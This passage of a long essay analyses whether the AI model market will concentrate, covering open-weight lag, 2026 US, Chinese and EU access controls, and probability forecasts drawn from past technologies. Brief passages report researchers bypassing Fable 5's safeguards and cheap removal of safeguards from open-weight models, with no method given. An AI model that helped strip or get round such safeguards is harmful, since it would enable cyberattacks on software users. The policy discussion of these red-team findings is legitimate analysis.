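The gap narrowed sharply between 2024 and 2025. After that, only the two figures from Epoch AI's general index are directly comparable. They rose from three months and 7 points to four months and 8 points, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills, which had been six to ten months, narrowed. The longer lags in September and October come from narrower tests, so they don't prove that open models were falling further behind. Overall,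 open models seem to have stayed roughly three to seven months behind since late 2025, with no clear trend.

Even a constant lag has a large effect on closed developers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates this effect with a model of how customers choose between products. In its data, the capability gap between the best model and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. This change alone would raise the share of demand going to alternatives to closed models from 19 to 39 per cent, and would double the rate at which competition reduces the value of each closed model. Customers would gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 per cent of their annual spending on closed models, depending on how strongly they respond to price. These effects are simulated, and the wide range for customer gains shows how much they depend on the assumptions.

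Prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cheapest model available at each level of performance on a test of graduate-level science questions. The price fell by a factor of 31 within a year at the highest level, but by a factor of only 1.7 at the lowest. Falling prices don't prove that a market is competitive, since telegrams and electricity also became much cheaper under monopolies. But closed models in the middle range suddenly became cheaper when open ones did not, which suggests that their developers were cutting prices to compete for customers and not merely passing on lower costs.

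### Reasons to expect lasting concentration

Akimitsu regards the work of Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra as the most rigorous economic analysis of this question. They argue that the market for large models tends towards concentration because of economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and skilled staff. Economies of scope arise when one product serves many purposes. The cost of training a model, for example, is spread across translation, programming and its other uses. Lasers show why this matters, since about half of the American producers disappeared after one design could do several jobs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND goes further and finds that the market has characteristics of a natural monopoly.

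Spending in 2025 and 2026 supports part of this argument. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's total has tripled. Epoch AI works out where such a difference would lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and increase it 33 per cent faster each year than the world as a whole does, their share after five years will be

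20% × 1.33⁵ ≈ 83%

Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, not a forecast. The two companies would have to raise ever larger sums to keep their lead, and Google is unlikely to give up its share of the world's AI computing power, which is about a quarter. But xAI's decision to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic fits the argument, since it moved chips from a weaker developer to a stronger one.

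The evidence for a natural monopoly is much weaker. A single developer could avoid the duplication of five companies each paying to train a similar model, but four of them were level in the spring of 2026, and investors were still willing to fund them. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Wang and Chen cite. The number of leading developers may well fall when that money becomes harder to raise. Nothing in the data so far suggests it will fall to one, and Korinek and Vipra's argument doesn't depend on that happening.

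### Reasons to expect continued competition

In May 2023 a Google engineer's memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". It argued that free models were catching up so fast that neither company could protect its lead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a similar case with later evidence. It argues that models are becoming a commodity, meaning a product that buyers choose mainly on price because suppliers' versions are much alike. It expects lasting profits to go to other layers of the industry, however much money the developers have. One of its examples is OpenAI's return to releasing open-weight models.

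The prediction has been largely right about access. A business that needs only the quality of the best model from six months ago can usually download one that matches it and run it on rented chips. OpenRouter traffic shows that many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. No developer has kept a technical lead for more than a few months.

Revenue has not matched the prediction that models would become a commodity. Customers increased their spending with Anthropic fivefold in five months, while free alternatives were about four months behind. For difficult work such as programming, a slightly better model can save hours of a skilled person's time, so quality matters more than the price difference. This could change once cheaper models are good enough for most tasks, as Clayton Christensen's theory of maturing products would predict. But the best models keep making new tasks possible,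 and cheaper models cannot yet do those well.

A few companies can also come to control a commodity market. Steel was a commodity in 1901, when J. P. Morgan merged the largest American producers into U.S. Steel. If profits do shift away from model developers, they will probably go to chip designers, cloud companies and the companies that control phones and browsers, whose markets are mostly harder to enter. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* likewise argues that open-weight models lower the barrier to entry but leave their users dependent on advanced chips and large cloud providers.

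### Models that help build their successors

AI developers already use their own models to write much of their code and to run experiments, and this could turn a small lead into a growing one. None of the six older industries had a product that did the research for its next version. Google's search engine came closest, since its users' clicks helped to improve it, but engineers still had to make the improvements.

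Suppose the leader's newest model doubles the speed of its research, while a follower can only use a model four months older that raises its speed by half. In a year, the leader does what would have taken 24 months at the original speed, and the follower does what would have taken 18. The gap widens by six months of work every year, even if both have equally good staff and the same amount of money.

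Limited computing power may slow the rate at which a leading developer pulls ahead by using better models in its research. If developers spend half their research time waiting for experiments to run, and better models don't shorten the wait, a leader that doubles the speed of the other half works only 1.33 times as fast overall. A follower that does the other half 1.5 times as fast works 1.2 times as fast overall. In a year the leader would do 16 months of work at the old pace and the follower 14.4, so the gap would widen by 1.6 months, compared with six if there were no waiting. The advantage would then depend mostly on who had the most chips.

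A follower can also buy access to the leader's model and then work at the same speed as the leader. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model for its own use, but it would lose the revenue from selling it. That would be harder to justify to investors while several rivals are selling models nearly as good. With a lead of a year or more, keeping the model private might become more profitable, and the public would not necessarily know, because models can be publicly compared only after developers release them.

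If AI were already doing much to help the leading developers pull away, open-weight models should be falling further behind. Their lag on Epoch AI's index has grown from three months to four, but that increase is small, and a single strong release by a closed developer could have caused it. The followers also benefit from AI, since their researchers can use both their own models and the leaders'. Much better evidence would be a lag that grew steadily on the same index through 2027 while the leaders' share of computing power stayed constant.

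## Government controls on access to AI models

Customers can still choose among a dozen or more AI developers, but governments could narrow that choice by law, as they did in English printing and American radio. In 2026 the US government influenced when two companies could sell their best models and to whom, although no statute clearly allowed this. Unlike the rulers who capped the number of printers, it has not limited the number of developers. The main American, Chinese and European measures differ widely in legal force.

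| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| US order on pre-release access | In force, voluntary for developers | Not mentioned |
| US export-control letter to Anthropic | Binding 12 to 30 June, then lifted | Not covered |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Government request, ended in July | Not covered |
| US House report on Chinese models | Recommendations only | Main subject |
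| China's controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, but some exporters must already register | Published technology exempt |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Lighter duties, except for the most powerful |

### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. The White House then drafted an order to give the government early access to such models. According to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, officials cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. President Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. The revision cut the government's access period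 from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can use a model before the public gets it. J. Benton Heath warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the partners could keep their privileged access indefinitely.

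Section 3(c) bars using the order to create mandatory licensing or approval for new models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the order as purely voluntary and predicted little change, because most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. That was a fair reading of the text, but the Commerce Department soon used a different law.

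### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few organisations working on cyber defence. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios story relayed by 9to5Mac.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed on sale.

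Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders had little other evidence, because the government had not published its letter when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

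The department's legal authority is also in doubt. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two new steps in the letter. The department appeared to treat a model itself, not only its weights or source code, as a technology it could control. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress is considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power in June. A customer with employees in Canada has sued. Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department lost two similar cases over radio in the 1920s.

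The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

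### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

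Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026). He gives his reasons more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), arguing that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval.

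"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and early July. The best evidence against the term is that Anthropic released its models over the administration's objections. A London printer after 1586 or an American broadcaster after 1927 needed permission before starting, whereas Anthropic needed it only once the letter arrived. But the practical difference is small, because a developer that might have to withdraw a product used by millions of people will want the government's agreement before launch.

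It is harder to say whether the description still fits. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September the administration announced another executive order and an industry accord, which the vice president presented as cooperation in place of regulation.

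### Rules for open-weight models

The Commerce Department could stop people from using Fable 5 because the model ran on servers under Anthropic's control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints, the obvious one being the moment before publication.

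In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China issued a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their committees had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. Finding every copy of a model would be harder than finding that equipment, because anyone can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product.

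The report has no legal force. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", so the chairmen object to who makes the open models that Americans use. A bill before Congress similarly promotes American open-source models and publicises the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

China proposed its own controls on 16 October, in a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Companies could export other listed technologies with a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip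 on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models over the internet, which is the kind of use the American letter restricted.

China's list of 23 AI technologies to be controlled is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Since August 2023, developers have generally had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public in China.

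The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must document its model, give information about it to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties. This exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. Developers of these models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

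Developers do not need EU permission before releasing a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, order their withdrawal and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How licensing favours large developers

Licensing adds costs that do not depend on a company's sales. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attempts to break its safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, this cost about $1 million, a trivial part of OpenAI's computing budget. The testing would be a serious expense for a start-up, but not for a company able to train a leading model. Fines can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A company with €50 million in turnover could in principle face an EU fine of €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover, while a large developer would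 pay at most 3 per cent.

Discretion probably matters more than cost. A company with lobbyists, former officials and staff working beside government testers is more likely to learn what an unpublished standard requires. Conner also worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, perhaps because he or his family had invested in the first. Choosing trusted partners spreads the advantage to other industries. If one of two competing software companies gets a better coding model a month early, the other loses business for reasons unrelated to its product.

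Review delays can hurt or help the leading developers. If open-weight models are four months behind, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of a closed developer's lead, and a foreign developer that faces no review gains ground. But a start-up would suffer more because it may have nothing else to sell during the review, whereas Anthropic still had its older models.

Open-weight developers have a bigger problem, because they cannot meet some of these conditions however much they spend. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, blocks some requests as they arrive and can withdraw the model. OpenAI pauses suspicious answers and reviews accounts. Developers can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's computer. A licence that required monitoring or recall would therefore in effect ban open weights, and closed developers would lose the competitors that do most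 to limit their prices.

### How licensing can restrain them

A licence can also carry duties. The government could require developers to sell access to every lawful customer on equal terms, as courts required local telephone companies to do for long-distance carriers after 1984. It could bar a licensed developer from merging with its competitors, or let inspectors check how it treats the businesses that depend on it. It could also exempt small companies, as the EU does when it reserves its heaviest duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

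Few of the 2026 measures do this. The EU's inspections concern safety, not competition. The American order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate, but developers have no duty to sell to them. So far, the strictest American controls have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, whereas the Radio Commission's early decisions generally favoured large stations.

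### The safety case for limiting access

The safety argument for controlling access is strongest in the case of hacking. A model that finds flaws in widely used software helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to fix those flaws. Giving selected organisations early access provides that time. The government can't secure early access from every developer through voluntary agreements. An essay on the website Just Security argues that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer, one under a hostile government's control, or one that later changes its mind. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

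Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. The House chairmen write that a few thousand dollars of computing can remove the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's standards institute also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The chairmen also cite public reports that the hacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

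Defenders of open models usually reply that regulators should count only the risk a model adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, makes this case and finds too little evidence to measure the added risk for most kinds of misuse. Zhipu's model weakens this argument because it gave everyone an ability that only a few had before. But the argument works well against the June letter, because if Kimi K2.7 could produce the exploit in question, switching off Fable 5 did not keep it from anyone.

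Defenders of open models also argue that these let researchers, hospitals and small companies work without a supplier's permission, and that wider use helps find flaws. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should protect them as if they did. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate model weights.

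There is a good case for temporary limits on the strongest closed models if defenders use the time to prepare. If open models catch up in four to seven months, a limit that lasts longer protects few people and leaves the partners chosen for access with an advantage. A permanent ban on open weights would need much stronger evidence, because it would hurt customers far more by reducing competition, and foreign developers could ignore it.

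### Copying, rival governments and the people who asked

Governments can find an illegal radio station by its broadcasts. A closed AI model is even easier to control, since a letter to one developer was enough to cut off customers around the world. Downloaded weights are harder to stop than the Dutch books that got past English customs officers, because the weights don't pass through a port and private use leaves no trace. Governments have a better chance of controlling the training of new models, which takes huge numbers of chips in large data centres.

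Governments are not cooperating much either. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Eleven days later the American letter barred foreigners from the newest version. China has encouraged its developers to publish open models, partly to gain influence abroad. This makes it somewhat like the Netherlands in the 1620s, although Dutch presses had no reason to stop selling to English readers. The House chairmen cite reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its best models, and say that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the United States and China each restrict exports for their own reasons, customers elsewhere could lose access even without an agreement between the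 two countries.

The Stationers petitioned for tighter control of printing in 1586, and the big broadcasters wanted the government to stop licensing newcomers in 1925. In 2026 leading AI companies mostly resisted government controls. They got the review period shortened, and OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6. But Anthropic has asked for strong rules that apply equally to all leading developers, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common standard for judging safeguard failures. Amazon's researchers had supplied the report that led to the June letter, and the House committees consulted leading American developers about their Chinese competitors. These companies may be right about the dangers, as the Stationers were right that some printers published treason. But requiring every developer to use safeguards that only closed models can have would also remove these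 companies' cheapest competitors.

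## From past cases to a probability for AI

The six famous technologies can support almost any probability between 25 and 88 per cent that AI will close, depending on how one interprets "control". Forecasts for separate layers of the industry can be more precise, but they rely more on current data about AI than on the history of technologies such as the telegraph. Both kinds of forecast need an outcome that two people who disagree about its probability would score the same way.

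### Outcomes that someone can check

Many predictions about AI are too vague to score. State of AI, which publishes predictions about the field, expects a major laboratory to return to releasing open-weight frontier models. Its test is political language about openness, backed by a model "capable enough to change developer behavior". Two judges could easily disagree about whether a given release passes. Four other outcomes would be easier to score at the end of 2030:

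1. How many developers had a model within 5 points of the best one on Epoch AI's general index for most of that year. In the spring of 2026 there were four: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.
2. What share of worldwide revenue from models and chatbots went to the three largest developers in 2030.
3. How many months the best open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on the same index, on average, in 2030.
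4. Whether developers in the United States or China could still lawfully publish the weights of a model close to the frontier.

Five points is a small gap. Epoch AI puts the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8.

Revenue is the hardest of these to measure. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* notes that data on market shares are hard to get, and The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers only start-ups, which leaves out Google and Meta. The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth because developers can train on public questions. Since the lag varies with the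 test, a forecast has to name its index in advance.

The strict test of closure can't be applied to AI yet because it requires ten years of control by one firm, cartel or licensing body. Even a company that took over the market tomorrow would not meet the test until the end of 2036. Counting the developers near the frontier is a substitute that gives an answer sooner.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. If it happened in k of n cases, and every underlying rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it happens in the next case is

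(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule amounts to adding two imaginary cases, one that closed and one that didn't. This keeps a forecaster from treating an outcome as certain because it has happened six times out of six.

The loose test counts a technology as closed if any important layer became concentrated. All six technologies meet it, so the rule gives 7/8, or 88 per cent. Four meet the strict test, which gives 5/8, or 63 per cent. Recoding the telegraph as open would leave three, which gives 50 per cent. Defensible readings of the same facts could put the strict count anywhere from one to six, so the rule can give a probability from 25 to 88 per cent without any evidence about AI.

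Agreeing on how to code each case would not remove much of the uncertainty. Even if we knew that four of the six cases closed, there would still be a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 34 and 87 per cent.

The rule also gives no date by which a market would close. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, so by the end of 2030 large language models will have been on the market for about ten years. If the telephone market is counted as opening in 1894, when Bell's patents expired, only radio passed the strict test within ten years of its market opening. One case in six gives a probability of 2/8, or 25 per cent. Someone who expects the AI market to close eventually could still think it unlikely to close by 2030.

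### Why the famous cases may mislead

The famous cases probably exaggerate how often technologies close, because writers rarely cover industries that stayed competitive. Suppose that 30 of 100 technologies closed, and that writers cover half of those but only a tenth of the other 70. The famous cases will then be 15 closures and 7 technologies that stayed open, so 68 per cent of them will be closures, compared with 30 per cent of all the technologies.

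By the strict count, four of the six technologies closed, or 67 per cent, but writers may be more likely to cover technologies that closed. If they were twice as likely to do so, the same record would suggest that half of all technologies closed. If they were more than four times as likely, it would suggest that fewer than a third did. Nobody has measured this bias, but correcting for it would probably lower the estimate.

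The six cases also overlap. Five are mainly American, and AT&T alone was involved in three of them, the telegraph, the telephone and radio. When cases share causes like this, each new one adds less information. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5, which is again only an illustration, makes the six cases worth 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7.

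Using 1.7 cases in Laplace's rule, with the same proportion closed, lowers the loose estimate from 88 to 73 per cent and the strict one from 63 to 58. The two imaginary cases that the rule adds now count for more than the six real ones, which moves both estimates towards 50 per cent, but that is only the rule's estimate when there is no evidence.

### Choosing a reference class

Anyone forecasting from past cases also has to decide which cases are similar to AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same person may be a smoker, a marathon runner and a resident of Glasgow, and each group has a different rate of heart disease. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency, as well as those that define it as a frequency.

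The usual reply is that some reference class is better than none. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for the outside view with the story of a team Kahneman had joined in Israel to write a school course on decision-making. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a specialist in school courses, then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

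Forecasting tournaments support starting from how often similar events have happened. From 2011 to 2015 Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran tournaments on world events for the American intelligence agencies. Volunteers who had about an hour of training, which included this method, were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those who had none. But most of the tournament questions closed within a year, and the specialist in Kahneman's story knew of many similar teams. Forecasts of the AI market's future have to cover a longer period, with few similar cases to draw on.

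*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes estimating one probability from making many predictions at once. Statistics cannot settle what a single probability should be, but making predictions gets easier when there are many of them. This is a good reason to replace the question of whether AI will move from open access to concentrated control with many smaller questions that have dates, because a forecaster who answers dozens of them can find out how often she is right.

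Statistics can also help to choose between classes. A University of Kent blog post describes a 2009 proposal by the law professor Edward Cheng to use Akaike's information criterion, which weighs how well a set of classes fits the past cases against how many classes it uses:

2 × (number of classes) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the record)

Keeping the six technologies in one class, with four strict closures, scores 9.6, where lower is better. Splitting them into four communication networks, three of which closed, and two other technologies, one of which closed, scores 11.3. The split fits the record slightly better, but not by enough to justify a second class, though with only six cases the choice of class is a matter of judgement.

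### Four possible classes for AI

The table applies the strict test to four classes. Except for the telegraph, telephone, radio, internet and electricity, the codings are rough, and someone else could choose different examples.

| Class | Cases | Closed by the strict test | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication networks | Telegraph, telephone, radio, internet | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Software | PC operating systems, web search, databases, web hosting | 2 of 4 | 50% |
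| General-purpose technologies | Watt's steam engine, electricity, computers | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Capital-heavy industries | Advanced chipmaking, large passenger jets | 0 of 2 | 25% |

The internet as a whole counts as open in the first row, but search counts as closed in the second, so the same events are counted as both open and closed.

Tim Wu used communication networks as his reference class. It fits AI models poorly, because chatbots lack the telephone's network effects and no shortage of radio frequencies limits the number of developers. It may fit personal agents better if they come to deal with one another and their makers refuse to connect them to rivals' agents.

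General-purpose technologies improve for a long time, have many uses in many industries, and become more valuable as other technologies adapt to them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses these criteria to compare AI with electricity and to explain why aircraft engines, which have few kinds of use, fall outside the class. The criteria describe how a technology affects the economy, but not who owns it. James Watt's patent let one firm control the most efficient steam engine in Britain until 1800, while electricity had hundreds of owners. The class is therefore more useful for forecasting how widely people will use AI than for forecasting how many companies will supply it.

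Software, like a trained model, is cheap to copy, and one or two companies often end up with most of the customers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats AI as the fourth wave of computing, after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. It argues that in each wave use spread widely while production became concentrated, though open-source software remained a counterweight. The comparison is weaker on costs, because another copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing, while every chatbot answer uses chips and electricity.

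Training leading AI models resembles other capital-heavy industries in that each generation costs more than the last. More than twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, and three do now: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Lockheed stopped making large passenger jets in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left Boeing and Airbus. China's COMAC has since entered with heavy state support. Neither industry came under one company's control, partly because governments paid to keep their own manufacturers in business. Several governments would probably do the same for AI companies. The main difference is that anyone can download an AI model that was close to the frontier a few months ago.

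Economists also choose different reference classes. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel whether a handful of firms would dominate AI, apparently soon after the release of ChatGPT. José Scheinkman expected AI to share some of the forces that concentrated search engines, while Darrell Duffie pointed to economies of scale in server farms. Richard Schmalensee rejected the question because he expected AI to become several markets and thought it was too early to predict most of them. Jonathan Levin thought the core technology might be highly concentrated while applications were widespread.

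Schmalensee and Levin's approach works best. Frontier models most closely match capital-heavy industries, many applications match ordinary manufactured products, and consumer chatbots match software. Markets for manufactured products usually keep several producers even after a shakeout. A forecaster who needs a single number could average the classes, but the result would depend on the weights. Equal weights on communication networks and capital-heavy industries give 46 per cent, while a weight of one-fifth on networks gives 33 per cent.

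### Published forecasts

Scholars disagree about where the market for models is heading. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, expect pressure towards concentration, even though they describe fierce competition among the leading developers. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, disputes that one firm could serve the market most cheaply and argues that antimonopoly measures could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. Neither work gives a probability for its position.

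Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026 (*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). They asked how many actors, including governments, would be able to build frontier models in 2035. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46 per cent leaned towards the low end and 54 per cent towards the high end. Only 10 per cent chose a score near the middle, so an average would reflect few respondents' views.

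Only 32 per cent of respondents aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. Among those aged 35 to 64, the majority reverses, with about 57 per cent expecting concentration. The respondents were mostly North American and knew more about foreign policy than about AI. The scale also had no obvious place for someone who expected eight developers.

Analysts at the bank HSBC expect OpenAI's share of the consumer market to fall from about 71 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent by 2030, according to Stocktwits' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reportedly Sees 220M Paying ChatGPT Users By 2030*. The market would still be highly concentrated, since OpenAI alone would contribute 56² = 3,136 points to the HHI. Fortune (2025) reports that HSBC also expects OpenAI to serve some 44 per cent of the world's adults by 2030 and still make no profit. If so, OpenAI could lead the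 market while depending on investors for funding.

Forecasts about the law suggest that governments are more likely to restrict particular releases than to ban open weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because the models were already on sale. The White House then asked for limits on GPT-5.6. If that request counts as a restriction, the event the experts were forecasting happened within a month.

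Few people have bet on open weights. In July 2026, the price on Polymarket implied a 17 per cent chance that the US government would ban an open-source model that year, according to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026). In 2024, the ten forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* gave a 25 per cent chance that a new American law would regulate such AI more tightly than closed AI. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the last American rule to control the export of model weights applied only to closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

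Sixteen traders on Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* put the chance at 75 per cent. One commenter objected that the gap was already less than a year, and on most measures he was right. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), a more careful forecast that seems to be automated, gives a 35 to 45 per cent chance that an open-weight model takes first place on a major leaderboard at some point in 2027, but only 13 per cent that it stays there for at least a quarter of the year. That is nearly twice as long as the typical lead, since The Decoder reports that the median model to top Epoch AI's index since early 2024 stayed there for about seven weeks.

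Even large panels have forecast AI badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 33 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the jump was from three solved to five, but the institute had already found that experts underestimated AI on three older tests. If experts underestimate AI, their probabilities for regulation may also be too low, because governments react to what models can do.

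### A forecast for each layer

The probabilities below are judgements, and all refer to 2030. Each starts from the class of past cases that best fits the layer and is then adjusted for current data on AI.

| Layer | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML sells at least 90% of EUV machines | 85% |
| AI chips | Nvidia supplies more than half of new AI computing power | 45% |
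| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google take more than half of spending | 75% |
| Frontier models | Four or more developers within 5 points of the best | 35% |
| Frontier models | Two or three developers, including the leader | 50% |
| Frontier models | One developer alone | 15% |
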